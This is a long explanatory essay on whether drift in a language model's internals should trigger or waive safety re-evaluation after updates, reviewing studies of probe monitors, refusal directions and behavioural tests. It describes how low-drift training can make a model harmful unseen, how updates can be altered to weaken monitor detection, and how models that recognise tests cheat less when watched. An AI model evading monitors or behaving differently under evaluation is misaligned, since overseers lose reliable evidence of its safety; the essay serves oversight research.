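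Duan also tried to predict which monitors would fail before testing them on the updated model. The predictor used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, and measurements of the probe and activations in the original model, but no drift readings. On kinds of cases left out of its training, its rankings had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for the best simple averages. Most of the predictor's performance came from basic facts about the case. In a separate comparison, these facts alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding all the measurements raised it only to 0.70. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which monitors to check first, but says it must not replace checking them.

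### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it may not reveal a failure that matters in use. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the developer sets the threshold T at 2.33 to flag 1% of them. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the monitor will flag 3.4% of harmless prompts, but the AUC will stay the same because the ranking of prompts hasn't changed.

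Shire and Kim found this in real models. They set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed through 16 public updates. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, though by Duan's criteria none of the monitors had gone stale. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the false-alarm rate roughly tripled even though CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer measured. A team that took the high CKA to mean low drift and left the monitor unchanged would have made a mistake.

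A stale monitor can undermine a safety case even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose the filter in the invented assistant's safety case were an activation monitor, and the June version gave exactly the same answers as the March version. The refusal rate would still be valid evidence, but the claim that the filter catches what the model wrongly fails to refuse would lose its support, because the company tested the filter on the March version's activations.

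In one of Shire and Kim's tests, an update to Mistral-7B-Instruct cut the monitor's detection rate for harmful prompts from 74% to 37%. If the assistant answers 5,000 of every million dangerous requests, and the filter has the same detection rates on those requests, the number of answers that reach users rises from about 1,300 to about 3,200. Tests of the model without its filter would not detect this increase.

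Shire and Kim propose running about 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. In the nine tests of their first group, this returned the false-alarm rate to its target but did not always restore the old detection rate. Their versions of Duan's realignment preserved the ranking but often left the false-alarm rate well off target. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering, because the reset monitor detected less than 2% of harmful requests when the researchers slipped ten well-chosen harmful prompts in among them.

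They recommend measuring the false-alarm rate after every update, and Duan recommends rechecking monitors after every fine-tune. Neither recommendation depends on a high drift reading, so the evidence on monitors supports a larger fixed minimum more directly than it supports a drift trigger. It is also a strong reason not to trust low readings where someone might tamper with the update. Shire and Kim deliberately altered updates to weaken detection of one category of harm. For one of three categories, they succeeded in three of five attempts, and the AUC check and an estimate of the false-alarm rate showed nothing unusual. Secret test prompts for each category exposed the attack, but the attack had not been designed to evade them.

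### Readings that direct the extra tests

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) build something close to a working drift trigger. They find seven directions in a model's activations, each for a trait such as honesty, sycophancy or power-seeking, by contrasting prompts that encourage the trait with prompts that discourage it. During fine-tuning, they regularly run 115 neutral prompts through the model and record how far the average activation has moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tunes of the same language model then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven measurements, and a prediction above 6% raises an alarm.

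On 468 saved model versions, fine-tuned on data not used to fit the method, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues call it a canary for deciding when to run more resource-intensive tests of behaviour. The low miss rate is only limited support for skipping those tests when the method flags nothing, because the method was fitted using examples of harmful fine-tuning, and much of the test data was bad professional advice, as was some of the fitting data. They warn that the method may need recalibration for a different architecture or training method.

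Internal measurements might also suggest what to test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ranks features by how much fine-tuning changed their activity. The features most relevant to misalignment ranked high even when the researchers used only prompts from the fine-tuning data. The researchers left open whether such features could help in writing a test that reveals the misalignment. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a probe to trace one harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B to particular training examples. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%.

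Identifying the individual prompts on which a model has got worse seems harder. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an old version answered correctly and a new one got wrong. They compared signals including the model's confidence, changes in its output probabilities, and drift in its final-layer activations. None was best across all tasks and updates. Their questions covered knowledge, mathematics and code, so the result might not hold for refusals. Still, a team shouldn't assume that the prompts with the most drift are the ones that need attention.

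*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library in which a behavioural test prompts internal measurement, the reverse of using internal drift to trigger evaluation. SafeTune scores drift as the fall in a model's average refusal rate across seven benchmarks. Its internal tools then locate refusal directions and safety-related neurons and layers, mainly to help decide where to intervene.

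Seth and colleagues do not accept a higher refusal rate alone as certification, and their results justify this caution. Fine-tuning on code cut Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate from 78% to 14% but barely changed Qwen3-4B's. One model fine-tuned on medical data refused 80% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 22% on another.

In a finance example, training a model on 1,035 loan decisions lowered its refusals of general harmful requests by only four points. But the model no longer refused any adversarial requests about fair lending, and the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. The original model had refused only 8% of those adversarial requests, so the larger problem was that the general benchmarks did not cover fair lending. The internal readings weren't a simple guide to repair either. They pointed mainly to the later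 layers, but strong steering there made the model much less useful, and gentler steering in the early layers worked better.

### Too many alarms

Harmless updates often change activations a lot, and a trigger that fires after nearly all of them doesn't help the team choose which to examine. The team may start to ignore it, or raise the threshold until it hardly ever fires. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload as one way monitoring can fail.

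In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, so a 15-degree threshold would have triggered re-evaluation in all eight cases. Yet the probes' AUC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027, and some probes improved.

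This is less surprising given the geometry. If the direction rotates by an angle θ, the gap between safe and unsafe prompts along the old direction shrinks to cos θ of its original size, which is still 82% at 35 degrees. But these alarms would not all have been false. Shire and Kim note that Tsatsos's probes, at their default threshold, flagged more harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on some of the successors.

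One reply is to use a metric that targets something that matters for safety. Shire and Kim compared two ways of detecting damaged monitors in 156 cases. A general statistical test for any shift in the scores of harmless prompts caught 97% of the damaged monitors but also flagged 46% of the undamaged ones. Estimating the false-alarm rate at the actual threshold caught 92% of the damaged monitors and flagged only 10% of the undamaged ones. Nghiem and colleagues' seven directions work on the same principle, since they can distinguish dangerous fine-tuning from benign fine-tuning that also causes a lot of drift. However, a targeted metric may miss harms it was not designed for, as the false-alarm estimate did in the deliberate attack.

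Another reply is to follow the alarm with a quick second check. Kramár and colleagues do this for individual prompts. Their probe settles the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to a language model, which gives a lower error rate than either alone. For model updates, a high drift reading would trigger a quick evaluation, and the team would run the full one only if the quick one found a problem.

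This limits the amount of testing, but it lets the team dismiss a high drift reading on the basis of a short test, which can miss the kind of change that caused the reading. A second stage that only repeats the fixed minimum adds nothing. The team could instead choose tests based on the reading, for instance by examining the model's answers on the reference inputs whose activations moved most, or by writing prompts about topics that model diffing has identified. Two weeks of varied post-training would probably produce a high reading on any general measure of drift, so without some way to choose tests based on the reading, the June trigger would amount to a larger fixed minimum for every update.

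## The view that tests of behaviour should decide

If the June trigger would in practice only add tests to every update, the team could drop the drift reading and work on better tests instead. On this view, the release should depend on what the updated model does, and the team should not use internal measurements to start, reduce or stop an evaluation. A refusal rate directly measures something the company cares about, whereas a distance between activations matters only if someone can connect it to a harm. Nobody has yet done so reliably for large language models.

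AI safety researchers have made two arguments that support this view, one about what persuades decision-makers and one about what can be proved with interpretability. Both are more limited than the view itself, because they still allow some use for internal measurements.

### Evidence that decision-makers will act on

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, makes the argument about persuasion in its essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. Suppose a deception probe fires more often when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape, but the model has never visibly misbehaved. Redwood Research doubts that this would persuade a company to withdraw the model or spend much more on safety, even if very strong theory and experiments supported the probe. The evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can recognise as bad, and even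 that might not be enough.

One commenter on *To be legible* objected that the essay hardly argued for this forecast about people, and suggested looking at how past dangers, such as CFCs and tobacco, led to large-scale action. Another compared probes to EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat a patient because of an EEG pattern alone, without outward symptoms, because such patterns have given early warning of illness before. A probe with a similar record of predicting misbehaviour might also persuade people on its own. Replying to a related point, the essay's author agreed that internal evidence would gain credibility if it matched misbehaviour people had already found, but thought this might have to happen many times in production models to make much difference.

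Starting a re-evaluation is a much smaller step than withdrawing a model, so it should take less persuasion. Redwood Research also notes that evidence too weak to persuade most people could still activate an earlier commitment, if someone enforces it. A drift trigger in a change-control procedure is such a commitment. The release team doesn't have to convince anyone that a high reading is alarming, because the company has already agreed to run more tests. The argument therefore weighs against blocking a release because of a drift reading alone, but hardly against using the reading to start tests. It doesn't address waiving re-evaluation, where the danger may be that a low reading too easily persuades a team with a deadline.

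### Why finding no deception proves little

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he argued against that belief in 2025. The argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily fake its answers but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda replies that this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. A model can spread one concept across many neurons, the tools for separating concepts make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd special cases alongside some tidy mechanisms.

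The hardest problem is proving that something is absent. Finding a mechanism for deception is important evidence, but a researcher who finds none may have missed it. Nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. This is a strong objection to waivers, which treat the failure to find a significant internal change as evidence that nothing dangerous has changed, but a weaker one to triggers, which need only positive findings.

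Nanda thinks neither behavioural tests nor measurements of a model's internals can make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable, but each may catch what the other misses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described probes as simple and boring but effective, and called for a portfolio of methods.

One reader objected to Nanda's argument, suggesting that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be deceptive. Another reader answered that existing explanations covered at most 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda accepted the first reader's idea in principle but doubted it was practical, partly because many small pieces that each make sense could combine into something unexpected.

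A stronger objection is that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers on every test, analysing those answers cannot tell them apart. Detecting some dangers may therefore require looking inside the model. A defender of behavioural tests can only try to find inputs that the two models answer differently.

A reader also worried that interpretations of a model would become outdated if the model kept learning. Nanda expected this only if the further training used a sizeable share of the total training compute, and thought developers would be able to refit their tools when it happened. Duan's results suggest that simple probes can fail after much less training. Many failed after small LoRA fine-tunes, though retraining the probes usually restored them.

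### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update, and adding one afterwards doesn't help detect the next unexpected problem. One response is to use software to look for patterns in how the old and new versions of a model answer ordinary requests. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, including Nanda, compared two ways of doing this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026).

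Both methods start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis such as "the new version gives shorter answers". The other method feeds the answers to a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder, a kind of sparse dictionary, and looks for features that are active in more of one model's answers than the other's.

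The simpler method performed about as well overall and described differences in more general terms. Neither method uses the internals of the models it compares. The autoencoder uses activations from the reader model as that model processes their answers. The result is therefore not evidence that tests of behaviour are as good as internal measurements.

The first of the three comparisons was between Qwen2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods showed that the fine-tuned version gave harmful advice. On 500 new prompts, an automated judge found this difference in only 3.4% of cases, but the fine-tuned version was the worse one in all of those. Only the simpler method detected that fine-tuning had shortened the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

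The second pair was the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview. The methods found changes that Google had not documented. The preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, against 0.7% for the stable version, and used mathematical notation about twice as often.

Both methods failed on the third pair, Gemma 2 9B and a version fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. They reported that the fine-tuned version gave shorter and poorer answers, which was true but only a side effect. The model never stated its assumption in any of the answers. Kempf and colleagues think that someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it. They also point out that their evaluation scores only the differences a method reports, so it can't measure how many the method missed.

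A release team could use the simpler method to look for unexpected changes without access to activations, if it uses enough prompts. A random sample of 20 prompts has about a 50% chance of missing a behaviour that appears on 3.4% of prompts.

### Counting changed outcomes

The count of changed outcomes in *RADE* is simpler still. Written as a rate, it is

D = Pr[ g′(x) ≠ g(x) ]

where x is a request drawn at random from expected use, and g(x) and g′(x) are the reference model's and the update's outcomes for it. In practice the team estimates D on a fixed set of regression tests. In the earlier example, 30 of 2,000 requests had different outcomes, so D was 1.5%.

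D doesn't measure changes in the content of answers. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave alarming replies to questions that the original model had answered harmlessly. Because both versions answered, those questions would add nothing to D. The team therefore also has to score the content of the answers.

Randomness can also make responses differ when the model hasn't changed. If a model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time, two attempts by the same version will have different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Kaplan cites a comparison of older GPT models in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. A D of 1.5% may therefore reflect no change. The team should check this by giving the March version each request twice and measuring how often its responses differ.

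### Measuring behaviour with known precision

Kaplan's instrument includes this comparison, and Kaplan also reports the smallest change it can reliably detect. The instrument has three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines resources or access that its task doesn't need. The second has 30 questions about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings, which Kaplan counts as one question because the answers tend to agree. The third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model labels each reply as aligned or not.

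Every version answers every question twice. Nothing changes between the two attempts, so the true difference between them is zero. Kaplan ran this check on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of them, the average number expected by chance.

Kaplan also found that the labelling model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' replies, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better labelling model. The labelling model doesn't have to be perfect either, because if it labels hesitant replies too harshly, it does so equally for both versions, and the error largely cancels when the team compares them.

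The smallest drift that the instrument detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 8B or in Qwen with reasoning switched off. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a team using a set that small could easily miss a large drop in refusals. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

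Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures takes much larger samples. Kaplan estimates that it takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. By the same calculation, the invented assistant's team would need about 4,700 requests per version, rather than the 2,000 it has, to reliably notice that the assistant's failure rate had doubled from 0.5% to 1%.

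A single overall score can also hide a serious change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, fine-tuning Qwen on harmful medical advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though self-interest worsened by about 18 points.

### A change that reasoning concealed

Kaplan tested the instrument on known amounts of drift by fine-tuning Qwen on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The table compares each resulting model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers. The behaviour rows show the percentage-point change in how often the model gave the aligned answer about self-interest. The internal row uses Nghiem and colleagues' method to show movement along the power-seeking direction, as a share of the movement when all the answers were harmful.

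| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Behaviour, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained only on correct answers, and the instrument could rule out a difference of more than about 3 points. That bound was valid for the setting Kaplan had tested, but the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. The model also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with it on. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, removed about four-fifths of this model's drift in self-interest.

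The model did not seem to be hiding bad intentions, since its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect again.

This result supports both sides. The usual behavioural test missed a large change that the internal readings showed, but a better behavioural test, run with reasoning off, found it without access to activations. Many customers shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the release team should test with reasoning both on and off in any case.

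The internal readings were also hard to interpret on their own. Training Qwen on correct advice shifted its power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift that harmful advice caused, but did not make it more self-interested. A team that saw only the reading could easily have rejected this version as more power-seeking. The same training also cut refusals of harmful requests by 31 points with reasoning off. Using this version as the baseline isolates the effect of bad data but leaves out the drop in refusals, so a release team also needs to compare the update with the March model.

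### Few inputs, and models that recognise tests

Even a precise test covers only the inputs someone chose. If the assistant does something dangerous on one request in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests will miss it about 90% of the time, but at a million requests a day it will happen about 100 times daily. A behaviour triggered by a secret phrase will almost never appear in random tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that developers can discover each jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, only by trying it. Seeing inside models might let developers block jailbreaks systematically, but nobody can do this yet.

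A more serious problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test, but the more test-like self-interest questions showed no less drift than the others. This is reassuring about accidental drift in small models, but it is little evidence about frontier models or deliberate concealment.

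In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and said the model does not always put this awareness into words. The rates seem to be rising. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for the newer Mythos 5.2 connects recognising a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

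A small experiment suggests a model can cheat much less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

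If the result holds more widely, it undermines comparisons between versions. The upgrade from 5.1 to 5.2 seems to cut cheating by 46 points with the line, but by 23 without it. A judge's bias cancels out when the judge treats both versions alike, but this error doesn't, because the versions respond differently to being tested. A team could therefore think a new version behaves better when it has become better at recognising tests.

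Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Kaplan recommends drawing questions unpredictably from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour from simulated deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested, or putting the same question to many copies that can't coordinate and looking for inconsistencies. These are still tests of behaviour, but checking whether they work may require internal evidence. Anthropic's figure of 43%, for example, came from an investigator using interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states.

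### Internal readings as a guide to testing

Redwood Research accepts that internal methods could help people find an input on which a model does something egregiously bad, or understand why an action is bad. It also warns against searching too hard, because with enough optimization almost any model might be made to look misaligned. A release team that uses model diffing to guide its extra tests should therefore report how many prompts it tried before one produced a bad answer.

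Internal readings can raise useful questions, as they did in Kaplan's experiment. The readings had changed but the model's answers had not, so it was unclear whether the model had resisted the harmful training or only appeared to. Switching off the model's reasoning answered that question and provided evidence that a release manager could read.

When the extra tests find nothing, a team that lets behaviour decide releases the update despite the high reading. With the Gemma model, a team that relied on the two text-based methods would have released a version with a hidden assumption that neither method had found.

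## Does a small internal change mean a small change in safety?

The case for a waiver depends on the bridging premise that low drift limits how much a model's behaviour can worsen. In some experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers deliberately made a model harmful while keeping a drift reading low, which shows that a model can become harmful despite a low reading. Other experiments measured ordinary updates that weren't designed to produce misleading readings. These matter more to a release team that trusts its own engineers.

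### Harmful models with low drift readings

Lu and colleagues ran two stress tests on Llama-3.1-8B. In each, they trained the model to answer harmful requests while keeping one kind of drift low, and tested it at intervals on 1,000 malicious requests not used in the training. They used a separate moderation model to count the harmful replies.

One test limited the distance between the model's weights and those of its safe starting point. Early in training, the distance was 0.90 and 8% of replies were harmful. By the end, the distance had fallen slightly to 0.88, but 73% of replies were harmful. The other test limited the average distance between activations, which stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful replies rose from 12% to 59%.

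Lu and colleagues also trained the model on a harmless task, deciding whether a text is positive or negative, with no limit on drift. Its weights moved a distance of more than 2, and its activations also moved further than the harmful model's. A team that skipped re-evaluation whenever the weight distance was below 1 would have spent weeks testing the harmless model and released the harmful one without re-evaluating it.

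The comparison shows that a low reading can't rule out a severe loss of safety. The bridging premise therefore fails for these two metrics unless the team knows that nobody limited drift during training. Because only the harmful runs had a limit on drift, the comparison doesn't show that harmful updates drift less than harmless ones without such a limit.

An outside attacker usually couldn't do this, since a customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the data but not the training objective. An insider or the publisher of an open model could. A developer might even do it by accident, because limiting drift is an accepted way to protect safety. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, Lisa, a defence that keeps the weights close to the safe model's, lowered the harmful share only from 71% to 52% on average over four tasks. A team that used such a defence would learn little from measuring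 a small weight distance afterward, because the defence itself keeps that distance small.

### Why a distance limit leaves room for harm

If models had only two weights, all those at a distance of 0.9 from the reference model would lie on a circle. With eight billion weights, they lie on the surface of a sphere in eight billion dimensions, and training can move a model a long way over that surface without changing its distance from the reference. Lu and colleagues explain their results by saying that so many weight settings satisfy the same distance limit that some of them are harmful, and training can reach those. When it does, the small distance falsely suggests that the model is still safe.

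A straight-line approximation shows how much the direction matters. Let g list how quickly the harmful share rises as each weight increases. A small change Δ in the weights then alters the harmful share by about

g · Δ = ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between g and Δ. A distance limit restricts ‖Δ‖ but leaves cos φ free to take any value from −1 to 1. In eight billion dimensions, a direction picked at random typically has a cosine of about 1/90,000 with g. A random change would therefore do almost nothing, while a change of the same length aimed along g would do about 90,000 times as much. Real training is not random, and most of it is not aimed at harm, so its effect falls somewhere in that enormous range.

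Blocking one harmful direction doesn't help much either, because harmful training can succeed in many others. Lu and colleagues ran eight trials that each confined harmful training to a small, randomly chosen part of the space of possible weight changes. All eight ended with more than 65% harmful replies. The eight weight changes were nearly at right angles to one another, as expected from the random choice.

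A similar problem arises when a team adds up activation changes over layers. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared how much each layer changed during fine-tuning with how much it contributed to the task. It covered sentiment classification, question answering and translation in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. To estimate each connection's importance, the researchers removed the relevant information from the input, for example by masking the answer in a passage, and calculated how the resulting change in activations would affect the score of the correct output. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of the performance, and they clustered in certain layers. These were not necessarily the layers that changed most, and the size of a layer's change was only weakly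 correlated with its importance.

Suppose the activations in layer 30 move by 10 units, and each unit lowers the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points. The activations in layer 12 move by only 0.5 units, but each unit lowers the refusal rate by 4 points. Layer 30 then accounts for nearly all the measured movement but lowers the refusal rate by only 0.1 points, while layer 12 lowers it by 2 points.

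The study did not examine refusals, so the idea that safety works like translation in this respect is only a guess. The study also found that when two dissimilar tasks relied on the same components, training on one did more damage to the other, and freezing the shared components recovered part of the loss. This finding is worth testing on refusals. If it holds, an update would damage refusals most when its task uses the components they depend on, even if total drift is small.

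### Public fine-tunes

Ordinary updates are a fairer test of a drift metric. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined 20 relatives of four aligned chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Nearly all the relatives were fine-tunes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At a middle layer of each relative, they measured the cosine between its refusal direction and the aligned model's, and the relative change in one group of weights. They used fifteen benchmarks to score resistance to harmful requests, resistance to requests for help with cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability.

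Among the 12 smaller models, the rank correlation between the cosine and the drop in the average of these four scores was about −0.23. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower cosine always went with a larger drop, and 0 would mean no association. Across all 20 models, the correlation was at most about 0.3 in magnitude. Han and Takahashi conclude that these results "do not support a deployment gate" and recommend scoring the model's behaviour instead.

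The average of four scores reflects more than safety. One fine-tune, DynaGuard, lost 10 points on it because it refused more harmless requests and lost general ability, although its safety score barely changed. Using the published safety scores alone, the correlation for the 12 smaller models is stronger, at about −0.49.

Three of the 12 models account for that association, however. The weights that Han and Takahashi measured had changed by 18.3% in these three and by at most 3.8% in the others. One of the three is the raw model, before its developer's alignment training. The other two have exactly the same figure, which suggests that their makers also started from the raw model, so these models had no alignment training to lose. Without the three, the correlation between cosine and safety loss is between -0.1 and 0.1, and the correlation between weight change and safety loss falls from 0.59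 to 0.23. With only nine models left, neither of these smaller correlations can be distinguished from chance.

Individual cases show how readings and outcomes can come apart:

| Model | Trained for | Cosine | Weight change | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder | programming | 0.97 | 1.9% | −13.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | following instructions | 0.98 | 2.4% | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | using tools | 0.71 | 0.1% | +18.5 |
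| code-instruct | programming | 0.41 | 18.3% | −3.1 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | content safety | 0.18 | 18.3% | −14.2 |

Sushi-Coder, a model modified to improve its programming, lost 13.5 points out of 100 on safety even though its refusal direction barely changed and the gap between its average activations on harmful and benign prompts kept 95% of its size. If a release team had skipped re-evaluation whenever the cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after modification was at least 0.95, it would have skipped five of the 12 models, including Sushi-Coder. The metric works better as a trigger for re-evaluation, since two of the three models with cosines below 0.5 had lost more than 14 points.

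Measuring at the wrong layer is enough to miss a change. One adapter for the 27-billion-parameter model, built to weaken refusals, changed only layers 48 to 63. Han and Takahashi measured at layer 28 and found a cosine of 1.00. Activations at layer 28 depend only on the layers up to that point, so no metric applied there could have detected the change. For several other models, measuring at a different layer or over different tokens shifted the cosine by about 0.5, although the models' behaviour was unchanged.

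The safety scores are also noisy. Three automated judges labelled the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. Such noise weakens correlations, so the true link may be somewhat stronger than the measured one. Noise would not account for a loss as large as Sushi-Coder's, though exactly how many points it lost is uncertain.

### Guard models after benign training

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that internal change does predict safety loss if the metric captures how a model organises its activations, and not just how far they have moved. They studied guard models, which screen requests for other models, and fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. Their drift metric is the average distance that activations moved along directions chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

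| Guard model | Drift | CKA with original | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 48.6 | 0.00 | 85% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 46.0 | 0.83 | 5% | 15% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 17.2 | 0.83 | 35% | 5% |

Granite Guardian is the clearest example of internal change and safety loss occurring together. After fine-tuning, its activations no longer differed at all between harmful and benign prompts, and none of its replies was a clear refusal or a harmful answer. But a team would have noticed that the model was broken just by reading a handful of replies.

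The other two models fit the argument less well. WildGuard drifted by far the least, yet the share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four benchmarks. LlamaGuard drifted almost as much as Granite Guardian but refused slightly more than before. CKA doesn't distinguish LlamaGuard from Granite Guardian either, since it was 0.83 for both. The refusal rates come from only 20 prompts, so WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% is a drop from seven refusals to one. The attack figures are more reliable, and they count against using the size of drift as evidence of safety.

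A fourth comparison counts more strongly against relying on these measurements, because two updates with almost the same drift and CKA differed nearly fivefold in how often attacks succeeded. Hossain and colleagues repeated WildGuard's fine-tuning with a penalty that protects the directions separating harmful from benign prompts. Drift was 17.17 with the penalty and 17.21 without it, and CKA was 0.86 and 0.83. Attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time with the penalty and 17.1% without it. Two measures of how well the model separates harmful prompts from benign ones were better with the penalty, but only by 7% to 9%. Nobody had tried to keep drift low in the version without the penalty.

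### Where the model moved

Studies that track particular directions give stronger evidence that internal change and safety loss occur together. Du and colleagues found that refusal directions drift during fine-tuning on logic problems and dialogue, and that the same training raised the share of successful attacks from 6% to 61% for LLaMA2, from 6% to 71% for LLaMA3 and from 19% to 69% for Qwen2. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the refusal-like phrases on a list. This test is crude, but a GPT-4o judge also rated the replies as much more harmful after training.

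They then penalised movement along the refusal direction during training. The drift shrank, and attack success fell to 29% for LLaMA2 and 36% for Qwen2, with almost no loss of task performance. The drift therefore probably contributes to the harm, although such a penalty also restricts training in other ways. For LLaMA3, attack success fell only to 63%, but a stronger penalty early in training brought it to 38%. The basic penalty offered less protection against deliberate harm, reducing attack success only from 67% to 56% when the training data for LLaMA2 also included 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests.

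Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, replace the single refusal direction with a small set of them, which together span a subspace. If the columns of B₀ are k perpendicular directions of length 1 in the original model, and those of Bₜ are the corresponding directions after t steps of training, their drift metric is

1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖

where ‖·‖ here means the sum of the matrix's singular values. The metric is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on just ten harmful examples, this drift rose steadily and closely tracked the rise in attack success. Discouraging changes inside the original subspace kept attack success near that of the base model.

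These results seem to contradict those of Han and Takahashi, who found little connection between the refusal direction and safety. Differences in study design probably explain much of the disagreement. Du and colleagues and Asif and Mohammadi Amiri followed a model through training, and almost everything that changes during a single run changes together. Han and Takahashi compared finished models from different makers, with different data. A release team with one finished update and one reading is in a situation closer to the one Han and Takahashi studied, because it needs to know whether updates with lower readings are safer than updates with higher ones.

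Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, come closest to answering that question for the weights. They define a danger direction V as the difference between the starting model's weights and those of a copy trained on unsafe answers, and a safety direction in the same way from a copy with extra safety training. The movement of an update along V is

p = (W′ − W) · V / ‖V‖

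This number depends on both the size and the direction of the change.

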